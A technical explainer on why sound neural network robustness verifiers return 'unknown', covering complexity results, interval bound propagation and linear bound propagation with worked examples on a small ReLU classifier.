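# Why sound neural network verifiers return "unknown" on safe inputs: loose bounds in interval and linear bound propagation

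## What a robustness verifier is asked and what its answers mean

Neural network verification uses a program to try to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, too many to test individually.

Researchers often try to prove that a network is robust, meaning that a small change to an input does not change the network's decision. Many image classifiers are not robust. Since 2013 researchers have been producing adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong after a very slight alteration. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) point out that it is extremely hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, but the requirement that small changes not affect the label can be written in one line. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved robustness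 at certain inputs for a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose 45 networks turn sensor data into advice such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict".

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. Fast verifiers estimate a network's worst case rather than calculate it exactly. The estimate is never better than the true worst case, but it is often so much worse that it proves nothing. The verifier then returns "unknown", even on inputs where no permitted change could alter the decision.

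### The network, the input region and the margin

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. In the networks considered here, the hidden layers (all but the last) then apply an activation function to each entry of Wx + b. In a ReLU network, this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The input z is called the neuron's pre-activation. A neuron is active when its pre-activation is positive and inactive when it is negative. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision.

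ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so for a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the whole network is one linear function plus a constant. Verification is hard because the pattern changes as the input moves.

The input region is the set of perturbed inputs being checked. It is usually an ℓ∞ box, which contains every input that differs from the original by at most ε in each coordinate. For an image, each pixel may become lighter or darker by up to ε, independently of the others. Other regions limit the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1) or their Euclidean length (ℓ2).

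The margin against another class is the score of the correct class minus the score of that other class. A classifier with ten classes has nine margins per input, and it picks the correct class when all nine are positive. If the smallest margin is zero, the decision depends on how the program breaks ties. An input is safe if all its margins stay positive over the whole input region, even if no one has proved it.

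Robustness thus becomes a minimisation problem, which Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) formulate in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The task is to find the smallest value that any margin takes in the region and check whether it is above zero. Subtracting one score from another is linear, so a verifier can fold it into the last layer and treat each margin as the single output, F(x), of a slightly different network. It then has to prove that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give the same formulation for α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

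### A classifier small enough to solve by hand

A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is enough to show most of what can go wrong. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, so the original input is (0, 0) and ε is 1. The hidden neurons are

a1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

a2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

a3 = ReLU(x1 + 1)

and the three scores are

y0 = 2.5

y1 = a1 + a2

y2 = 1 − a1 − a2 + a3

At the centre, a1 and a2 are 0 and a3 is 1, so the scores are 2.5, 0 and 2. Class 0 has the highest score and is the correct class. The margin against class 1 is 2.5 − a1 − a2. The margin against class 2 is 2.5 − (1 − a1 − a2 + a3), or 1.5 + a1 + a2 − a3.

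Since x1 is at least −1 throughout the region, the third neuron's pre-activation x1 + 1 is never negative. The ReLU leaves it unchanged, so a3 equals x1 + 1 and the margin against class 2 simplifies to 0.5 + a1 + a2 − x1.

The other two neurons switch on or off along the square's two diagonals, where their pre-activations change sign. The diagonals divide the square into four triangles, and both margins are linear inside each one.

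| Triangle | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | a1 + a2 | Margin against class 1 | Margin against class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2x1 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5 + x1 |
| Top | ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 + x2 |
| Bottom | ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5 − x2 |
| Left | ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 − x1 |

In all four rows, a1 + a2 = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|), so the margin against class 1 is 2.5 − x1 − max(|x1|, |x2|). Both x1 and the maximum are at most 1, and both equal 1 whenever x1 = 1. The smallest margin against class 1 is therefore 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which occurs along the whole right edge of the square.

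The two x1 terms cancel in the margin against class 2, leaving 0.5 + max(|x1|, |x2|). Its minimum is again 0.5, at the centre, and it rises to 1.5 on the border. Both margins have positive minima, so the input is safe.

The margin against class 2 also shows why testing a few well-chosen points cannot establish robustness. A linear function on a box always reaches its minimum at a corner, so checking the corners would be enough. Here the margin is 1.5 at all four corners, three times the true minimum, which occurs in the interior where the linear pieces meet.

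### What a computed bound proves

Nobody can draw up such a table for a network of realistic size, so fast verifiers instead compute a lower bound, a number guaranteed not to exceed the true minimum margin. If this bound is positive, every value of the margin is positive and the proof is complete.

A lower bound of zero or less does not show whether an input is safe. Suppose a verifier computes −0.4 for the margin against class 1. This is a correct lower bound for the classifier above, where the input is safe because the true minimum is 0.5. Adding 0.8 to the score y1 lowers the true minimum to −0.3. Class 0 still wins at the centre, but at x1 = 1 class 1 scores 2.8 and class 0 scores 2.5, so the input is no longer safe, yet −0.4 is still a correct lower bound.

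The looseness of a bound is the distance between the computed bound and the true minimum. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calls it the approximation error. The computed bound equals the true minimum minus the looseness, so a verifier proves a margin positive only when the looseness is smaller than the true minimum. For the small classifier, the looseness must be below 0.5 for both margins. An input with a true minimum of 0.01 is just as safe, but the verifier can prove this only if the looseness is below 0.01.

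Verifiers return one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that the program has proved the input safe, which requires a positive bound on every margin. "Falsified" means that it has found a counterexample, a specific input in the region for which some margin is not positive. The verdict is "unknown" in every other case, including a timeout. A negative bound alone never justifies "falsified", because it doesn't provide a counterexample. Finding one requires an adversarial attack (a search for inputs that change the decision) or an exact solver. If the small classifier had bounds of 0.2 against class 1 and −0.1 against class 2, the verdict would be "unknown", even though the margin against class 1 is proved positive.

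A verifier is sound if it never reports "verified" when a violation exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every case correctly. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Bound propagation, which computes guaranteed ranges for a network's values layer by layer, is sound but in general incomplete. Katz and colleagues proved that their procedure, Reluplex, is both sound and complete, but such proofs assume exact arithmetic, and real programs round their numbers. A complete verifier can also be slow, so one with a 30-second limit returns "unknown" if it has not decided the case by then.

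People accept incomplete methods because they are much faster, as early measurements show. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, noted that Reluplex could take a few hours to verify a single input of a network with 300 hidden neurons. Their own bounding methods handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on one processor core, but were less precise. On small networks, where a comparison was possible, the exact radius within which no input changes the decision was two to three times the radius they could certify.

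### Why some unknowns are unavoidable

The hand calculation went through the possible patterns of active neurons one by one. Three ReLU neurons allow eight patterns, of which only four mattered. A network with n ReLU neurons allows up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Complexity theorists study whether a cleverer method could always avoid this growth.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time stays below some fixed power of the size of the problem, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. The hardest problems in these two classes are called NP-complete and coNP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would imply P = NP. Complexity theorists generally assume that P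 ≠ NP.

Deciding whether a region contains an input that violates the property is NP-complete, and deciding whether every input in the region satisfies it is coNP-complete. The two questions always have opposite answers, so an algorithm that decides one also decides the other. Katz and colleagues addressed the first question for arbitrary linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) proved that the second is coNP-complete for the property relevant here, that the class stays the same throughout an ℓ∞ box.

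The hardness proof of Katz and colleagues turns logic into a network. It starts from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each a choice among three literals (variables or their negations). Every variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and negation becomes 1 − x. For a clause with literals q1, q2 and q3, a small group of neurons computes

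1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results. With n clauses the sum reaches n only if an assignment satisfies all of them, so anyone who could decide whether the output can reach n could solve 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in this argument. One gap is that it fails to exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude them by adding neurons that compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), for a tiny ε, and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = 1/2 the result is 0, which is allowed. If every variable is 1/2, the literals of each clause add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as satisfied, whatever the formula. Requiring the result to equal ε would leave only x = 0 and x = 1.

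The other gap was in the certificate. Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input itself but did not show that its coordinates can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of active and inactive neurons. Fixing this pattern leaves a linear program, a problem with only linear constraints, which is solvable in polynomial time. The theorem stands, and their argument also shows that the whole problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit.

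Verification remains hard under some other restrictions on the network. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), it is hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output, when the question is only whether the output stays on one side of a threshold. Checking one margin in a network shaped like the small classifier is a problem of this kind. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved the same hardness for deep, narrow networks with one input and four neurons per hidden layer.

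Verification is easier when a network has both few inputs and few layers. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each has at most on the order of n^(hd) linear pieces, which a program can enumerate. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) showed that this enumeration is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time in the worst case. With one hidden layer and a 28 by 28 pixel image as input, the exponent is already 784.

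### Approximate answers are hard too

A verifier can use a good enough bound instead of the exact minimum, so an approximation with a guarantee might be enough. Weng and colleagues studied such approximations for the minimum adversarial distortion r₀, the distance from the original input to the nearest input that changes the decision. A certified radius r is a lower bound on r₀, and the ratio r₀/r measures how loose that bound is. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, so the theorem concerns guarantees as weak as the true distance being at most nine times the certified radius. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they also ruled out algorithms that run in 2^o(n^c) time, for some constant c between 0 and 1.

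Their theorem covers only ℓ1 distance, and the proof shows why it does not simply extend to ℓ∞ boxes. The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element. In the simplest version, each set becomes an input that is 0 or 1, each element becomes a hidden neuron, and the output is positive only when the chosen sets cover every element. The ℓ1 distance from the all-zeros input is the number of chosen sets, so the minimum distortion is the size of the smallest cover, which is known to be hard to approximate. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single input, so it equals 1 whether two sets are chosen or two hundred, and minimizing it does not give the size of the smallest cover.

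Another kind of hardness result for ℓ∞ boxes applies directly to looseness. Bournez and colleagues showed that approximating a network's minimum output to within certain constant errors is NP-hard on the interval from 0 to 1, which is a one-dimensional ℓ∞ box. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives a related result for a network applied repeatedly to its own output, for any error below 1/4. Allowing a larger constant error does not make the problem easier, because the network's output can be rescaled. Suppose a polynomial-time method guaranteed a looseness of at most 100 on every network. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10,000, computing the bound, and dividing it by 10,000 would then give a looseness of at most 0.01 on the original network. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed limit on its looseness across all networks.

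### What this means for fast verifiers

If P ≠ NP, every sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time fails to prove some safe inputs. A sound verifier never returns "verified" on an unsafe input, so if it also returned "verified" on every safe one, it would decide a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. Across all networks, there must be infinitely many of these failures, since a programmer could fix a finite number by storing them in a table. This holds however the verifier computes its bounds, so it also applies to methods not yet invented. A complete verifier avoids these failures only by taking more than polynomial time on some inputs.

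Under the stronger assumption that NP ≠ coNP, for any proof format that a program can check in polynomial time, some safe inputs have no proof of polynomial length. An unsafe input always has a short proof that it is unsafe, namely a counterexample.

All of these results describe the worst case over all networks, and the proofs use networks translated from logical formulas or covering problems. Networks trained on data may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues expected their algorithm to perform poorly in the worst case, but they still used it to verify properties of aircraft networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, partly because many of those neurons turned out not to matter during the search. The theorems do not predict the share of test inputs for which a verifier will return "unknown".

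They also do not explain any particular "unknown" verdict. The small classifier has a complete safety proof that fits in a four-row table. If a fast verifier returns "unknown" on it, the cause is that the verifier's own approximations loosened the bound by at least 0.5, not NP-hardness.

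## Bounding a network with intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest form of bound propagation, keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network. It fails to prove that the small classifier's input is safe.

Interval arithmetic is much older than its use on neural networks, and Ramon Moore's *Interval Analysis* (1966) is a standard reference. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied intervals and more precise shapes to large networks using abstract interpretation, a general theory of analysing programs by replacing sets of values with simpler sets that contain them. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) used the same theory to train networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) then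 showed that training can make even plain interval bounds tight.

### Passing a box through the layers

Suppose that each input xⱼ of an affine layer Wx + b lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. IBP describes this range by its centre μⱼ = (lⱼ + uⱼ)/2 and its radius rⱼ = (uⱼ − lⱼ)/2. The centres and radii of the layer's outputs are

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. If xⱼ moves away from its centre by at most rⱼ, an output with weight w on xⱼ changes by at most |w|rⱼ. The output changes most when every input moves in its worst direction at once, and r′ adds up these largest changes. The limits are then μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. In a box, the inputs really can all move in their worst directions together, so these limits are exact for any single output of a single affine layer.

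ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps the range from l to u exactly onto the range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). The same rule works for other increasing activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh.

IBP is sound because each step produces a box that contains every value the layer can output from the previous box. The first box is the input region, so the true values at every later layer, up to and including the margin, lie inside their boxes. The boxes may also contain values that the network never takes.

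The centre-and-radius form also saves time. Computing lower and upper limits directly takes four matrix multiplications per layer, because positive and negative weights need opposite limits of their inputs. Centres and radii take two, and an ordinary forward pass takes one, so IBP needs about as much computation as two forward passes. When Gowal and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on one graphics card, each pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with IBP and 1.5 seconds without it.

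### Intervals on the small classifier

In the small classifier, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The formulas give these ranges:

| Neuron | Pre-activation | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| a2 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| a3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

All six ranges are exact, but the margin bounds computed from them are loose. The margin against class 1 is 2.5 − a1 − a2, which is lowest within these ranges when a1 and a2 are both 2, so IBP's lower bound is −1.5. The margin against class 2 is 1.5 + a1 + a2 − a3, which is lowest when a1 and a2 are both 0 and a3 is 2, so its lower bound is −0.5. The true minimum of each margin is 0.5, so the bounds are too low by 2 and 1, respectively. Neither bound is positive, so the verifier returns "unknown".

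No input produces either of these combinations. The first neuron reaches 2 only at (1, 1), and the second only at (1, −1). Their sum never exceeds 2, but IBP bounds it by 4, and this gap accounts for the whole looseness of 2. The third neuron, a3, equals 2 only when x1 is 1, and there a1 + a2 is 2, not 0.

IBP can prove the input safe if the input region is small enough. For any ε up to 1, its lower bounds on the margins are 2.5 − 4ε against class 1 and 0.5 − ε against class 2, which are both positive when ε is below 0.5. The input is actually safe for every ε below 1.25, where the margin against class 1 first reaches zero, so IBP can certify only up to 40% of the true safe radius.

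### Repeated variables

Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as if it varied independently. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives the example of x − x for x between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but interval subtraction gives the range from −1 to 1, because it allows the first x to be 0 while the second is 1. A single affine layer avoids this mistake because it has only one weight for each input, so x − x would have weight 0. The mistake arises when an input passes through several neurons whose outputs are later combined, as x1 does through a1 and a2.

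The bounds therefore depend on how a network computes its function. Take the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two ways to write it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, the true range is 0 to 1. IBP gives −1 to 2 for the first formula, where x occurs twice, and exactly 0 to 1 for the second, where x occurs once.

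In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) add up rising steps like the second one to build any increasing piecewise linear function of one variable. The interval bounds are still exact, even though x occurs many times. All the steps are lowest at the left end of an interval and highest at the right end, so their extremes occur together.

### New boxes at every layer

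Between layers, IBP keeps only a range for each neuron, which encloses the neurons' joint values in a new box. Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them also contains the corner (0, 3). The expression 2x1 − x2 is at least −1 at all four points but −3 at that corner, so an analysis that keeps only the box cannot prove that the expression stays above −2.

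The same thing happens in the first layer of the small classifier. As x1 and x2 vary over their square, the pair (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) fills a diamond with an area of 8. IBP replaces the diamond with a square with an area of 16. The corner (2, 2) of this square, which produces the bound of −1.5, lies outside the diamond. Repeated variables and re-boxing both describe the same error here, because in each case IBP does not track the dependence between two values computed from the same inputs.

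Over many layers this error can compound. Consider a layer with the matrix

(1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

and no activation function. Applying it to the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1 gives a tilted square of the same size. A second application restores every point to its original position. IBP encloses the tilted square in an upright one with radius √2, and after the second layer it has a radius of 2, although the true radius is 1 again. The computed radius grows by a factor of √2 per layer. After 20 layers it is 1,024, and the true radius is still 1. The same growth can occur in a ReLU network, because biases large enough to keep every neuron active shift the centres but do not change the radii.

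For two affine layers W₁ and W₂ with all ReLUs between them active, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|r, but IBP computes |W₂||W₁|r. The IBP radius can be larger because IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative contributions from the same input cannot cancel. If no weight is negative, there is nothing to cancel and the two radii are equal.

Gehr and colleagues measured how much this matters on a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They tested 60 input regions, made from ten images and six sizes of perturbation, in which each of the brightest pixels could become brighter independently. Intervals proved 11 regions safe. Zonotopes, which are images of boxes under affine maps and can represent the diamond above exactly, proved 43 safe. Both methods are sound, so intervals left at least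 32 safe regions unknown. On a network of the same size for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, intervals proved 25 regions safe and zonotopes proved 35.

### Merging the margin into the last layer

A verifier can compute a range for each score and then subtract, or it can fold the subtraction into the last layer first, as in the small classifier's margins above. Folding it in is never worse. Suppose that hidden neuron i has radius rᵢ, weight cᵢ in the correct class's score and weight dᵢ in the other score. The two methods give the margin the same centre but different radii:

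Separate scores: the sum of (|cᵢ| + |dᵢ|)rᵢ

Merged margin: the sum of |cᵢ − dᵢ|rᵢ

The merged radius is smaller whenever a neuron with a non-zero radius has weights of the same sign in both scores. Each such neuron tightens the lower bound by 2 min(|cᵢ|, |dᵢ|)rᵢ. Neurons with weights of opposite signs, or with a zero weight in either score, do not tighten it.

Merging does not tighten the bounds for the small classifier, because its correct score is the constant 2.5. If we add a3 to all three scores, the margins and their merged bounds of −1.5 and −0.5 stay the same, but the separately computed ranges become 2.5 to 4.5 for y0, 0 to 6 for y1, and −3 to 5 for y2. Subtracting the upper bounds of y1 and y2 from the lower bound of y0 gives margin bounds of −3.5 and −2.5, both looser by 2. This is the same error as in x − x, because the subtraction treats the two occurrences of a3 as independent.

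In their training experiments, Gowal and colleagues found that merging gave a small but consistent improvement, especially for models with limited capacity. Merging removes only the repetition introduced by the final subtraction, so it does not restore relationships between values that the interval bounds discarded in earlier layers.

### No network for |x| has exact intervals

Some networks have better interval bounds than others that compute the same function, but for some functions no ReLU network has exact bounds. Bounds are exact if IBP finds the true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no ReLU network that computes |x| has exact interval bounds.

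The most familiar such network is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x between −1/2 and 1/2, each term lies between 0 and 1/2, so IBP gives an upper bound of 1, while the true maximum is 1/2.

The proof starts with two inputs, −1 and 1, that have the same output, 1. In this network, their hidden values are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the final addition gives 1 for both. The midpoint, (1/2, 1/2), also sums to 1. No input produces these hidden values, but the box that IBP computes for inputs between −1/2 and 1/2 contains them. IBP's output interval therefore includes 1, although |x| never exceeds 1/2 for these inputs.

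Mirman and colleagues extend this argument to every ReLU network by breaking the network into elementary operations. Copying a value or multiplying it by a non-zero constant never gives the same result for two different inputs. Addition and ReLU can, but then some point strictly between those inputs also gives that result. For addition, the midpoint of the two input pairs has the same sum. A ReLU gives two different values the same result only by sending both to 0, and it also sends everything between them to 0.

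The second step is to show that if a box lies strictly inside the range of a layer's values, then IBP on some smaller input interval gives a box that contains the first box. So for every network that computes |x|, IBP's output bounds include 1 on some interval strictly inside −1 to 1, even though |x| is below 1 everywhere on that interval.

The theorem also limits what IBP can verify. Take three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with a negative output for the outer two and a positive output for the middle one. A network with one hidden layer can give the right sign at every distance below 1 from each point. Any network that does so must output 0 at −1 and 1, by continuity. Whatever the network's weights or number of layers, the theorem then gives an interval strictly between −1 and 1 for which IBP's output bounds include 0, so there is some radius below 1 at which the middle point is safe but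 IBP cannot prove it.

A stronger limit applies to networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues considered points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and networks that output exactly 1 or −1 at those points. For any radius α up to 1, IBP cannot prove such a network robust at every point if there are at least 2/α + 5 points. When α is 0.5, this happens with nine or more points.

### Nearly exact intervals are always possible

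In 2019, Baader and colleagues had proved a result that seems to point the other way. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in that set,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on B, and n♯(B) is the range IBP computes for n. Both computed limits are thus within δ of the true ones. A box may be a single point, so the network's output is also within δ of f everywhere.

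Their construction cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice. Each network adds up "bumps" and clips the sum at 1. A bump is a function that equals 1 on one cell or block of a fine grid and falls to 0 before the neighbouring grid points. Even under IBP, the clipped sum stays between 0 and 1, so no slice can add an error larger than its height. IBP gives exactly 1 for a slice if f is well above it throughout B, and exactly 0 if f is well below it throughout B. At each end of the range, at most two slices can cause an error, and their errors add up to at most δ.

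Baader and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = −x³ + 3x and five slices, so that δ is 1.6. For inputs between −1 and 1, f ranges from −2 to 2, and IBP gives bounds of −2 and 1.2 for the constructed network. These bounds are sound for the network's own outputs. The upper bound can be below the maximum of f because the network approximates f rather than computing it exactly.

The two theorems are compatible because one requires exact bounds and the other allows an error δ. For |x|, different networks can achieve errors of 0.1 and 0.001, but no network achieves an error of 0. In the example of three points on a line, the function 1 − |x| has the right sign near each point and stays at least 1 − α away from zero at radius α. For any fixed α below 1, we can choose δ smaller than 1 − α, and IBP then proves the corresponding network robust at all three points. As α approaches 1, δ has to shrink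 towards 0, so no single network works for every radius below 1.

The impossibility result also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved that for any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network matches the function, rounded to floating-point values, with exact interval bounds. That range contains finitely many floating-point inputs, so the bounds have to be exact on only finitely many boxes.

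These existence results guarantee that a different network with similar outputs and better bounds exists, but they don't tighten the bounds of an already trained network. The different network may also be enormous. In the construction of Baader and colleagues, a grid with ten steps per pixel has more than 10⁷⁸⁴ points for a 28 by 28 image.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) gives a smaller construction that also works for activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, but proves that no efficient construction exists in general. This fits the hardness results for approximate verification. If a program could quickly convert any ReLU network into one with nearly exact intervals, IBP on the new network would quickly approximate the original's minimum to within any chosen error, which is impossible unless P = NP.

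## Bounding a network with linear functions

Unlike IBP, linear bound propagation tracks how neurons depend on the same inputs. It finds a linear function of the inputs (possibly with a constant term) that never exceeds the margin, then minimises it over the input region, which takes one line of arithmetic. Affine layers are already linear, so all the error comes from replacing ReLUs with straight lines.

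The best-known versions are Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly, which two research groups published between April 2018 and January 2019. All four use the same line as the upper bound on a ReLU and differ mainly in the line they use as the lower bound.

### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

Suppose a verifier has computed limits l and u for a hidden neuron's pre-activation z. These limits are the neuron's intermediate bounds. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, because the limits do not settle whether it is active. The graph of the ReLU over this range runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u). A straight line between the two ends closes a triangle, which Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, described with three inequalities for the neuron's output a:

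a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

This is the triangle relaxation. Its corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) all lie on the graph, so any convex set that contains the graph also contains the triangle. The triangle is therefore the smallest convex set that contains the graph, and Salman and colleagues call it the optimal convex relaxation of a single ReLU.

The triangle's side along the horizontal axis has length |l| and the opposite corner has height u, so its area is |l|u/2. The vertical gap between the upper line and the ReLU is largest at z = 0, where the ReLU is 0 and the line is at −lu/(u − l). For a range from −2 to 2, the area is 2 and the largest gap is 1. For a range from −2 to 0.1, the area is 0.1 and the largest gap is about 0.095, so a neuron that is almost always inactive adds little error.

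A stable neuron adds no looseness. If l is at least 0, the output equals z over the whole range, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. The ReLU is a straight line in both cases, so the verifier uses that line as both the upper and the lower bound. In the small classifier, a3 is exactly x1 + 1. If every ReLU in a network is stable, the network is linear on the input region and the bound is exact. In the earlier example of 20 rotating layers, IBP computes a radius of 1,024, while linear bounds give the true radius of 1.

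Ehlers gave the inequalities for all neurons to a linear programming solver, but such solvers are slow on large networks. Weng and colleagues found that Fast-Lin and a companion method ran 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods based on linear programming. Their certified radii were usually within about 10% of those from the slower methods and always within 35%.

The method is fast partly because it keeps one line below each ReLU instead of two. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) explains that two lower lines per neuron could make the number of constraints explode. Ten neurons with two lower lines each already give 1,024 combinations to carry back to the preceding layer. The single lower line is a ≥ λz, where the slope λ is any number from 0 to 1. It is sound for every z, since λz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.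 The upper line is valid only between l and u, so the method is sound only if these intermediate bounds are sound.

### Substituting backwards from the margin

Write hₖ for the outputs of hidden layer k and zₖ for its pre-activations, with h₀ = x, so that

zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ

hₖ = ReLU(zₖ)

The margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. Starting from this exact expression, the verifier works back towards the input. At each stage it holds a row of coefficients A and a constant d for which F(x) ≥ Ahₖ + d everywhere in the input region. Two steps take it back one layer:

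1. Replace each ReLU output with a line. If its coefficient in A is positive, the margin is smallest when the output is smallest, so use the lower line λz. If the coefficient is negative, use the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l).
2. Replace zₖ with Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ and collect the terms. If A now stands for the coefficients after step 1, the new coefficients are AWₖ and the constant grows by Abₖ.

Step 1 can only lower the expression and step 2 leaves its value unchanged, so the result is always a lower bound. Collecting terms lets an earlier neuron's positive and negative contributions cancel, which cannot happen in IBP.

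Once only the inputs remain, the bound has the form Ax + d. On a box with centre x₀ and radius ε, its minimum is

Ax₀ + d − ε(|A₁| + |A₂| + …)

The bound for an ℓ2 region uses the Euclidean length of A instead of the sum of absolute values, and the bound for an ℓ1 region uses the largest absolute value. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) gives the general formula, which follows from Hölder's inequality.

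The small classifier's margin against class 1 is 2.5 − a1 − a2. Both coefficients are negative, so both neurons get their upper lines. Their pre-activations lie between −2 and 2, and the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting gives

2.5 − ((x1 + x2)/2 + 1) − ((x1 − x2)/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x1

The x2 terms cancel, and the minimum is −0.5, at x1 = 1. The true minimum is 0.5, so the looseness has fallen from 2 with IBP's bound of −1.5 to 1, which is still too much. The remaining error comes from the line for a2, which is too high by 1 at the corner (1, 1), where the pre-activation of a2 is 0. The line for a1 is exact there.

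### Two hidden layers

Singh and colleagues illustrate DeepPoly with a network that has the same input box and the same first two neurons, a1 and a2. Its second hidden layer computes

b1 = ReLU(a1 + a2)

b2 = ReLU(a1 − a2)

Suppose the margin is 5 − b1 − b2. The verifier first needs limits for a1 + a2 and a1 − a2, and it finds them by the same substitution, treating each in turn as the output. Upper limits reverse the sign rule, so positive coefficients get the upper line. With slope 0 for the lower lines, a1 + a2 is at least 0 and at most x1 + 2, which is at most 3. IBP would give an upper limit of 4. The other pre-activation, a1 − a2, lies between −2 and 2. So b1 is stable and equals a1 + a2, and b2 is unstable with upper line (a1 − a2)/2 + 1. Going back one layer gives

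5 − (a1 + a2) − ((a1 − a2)/2 + 1) = 4 − 1.5a1 − 0.5a2

and the upper lines for a1 and a2 turn this into

4 − 1.5((x1 + x2)/2 + 1) − 0.5((x1 − x2)/2 + 1) = 2 − x1 − 0.5x2

The linear lower bound has a minimum of 0.5 over the box, so the verifier has proved the margin positive. The margin's true minimum is 1. IBP gives −1 because it allows b1 to reach 4 while b2 reaches 2.

### What the intermediate bounds cost

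When the intermediate bounds are already available, bounding one margin takes a single backward pass, which multiplies a row of coefficients by each weight matrix once. Li and colleagues compare the running time to that of computing a gradient.

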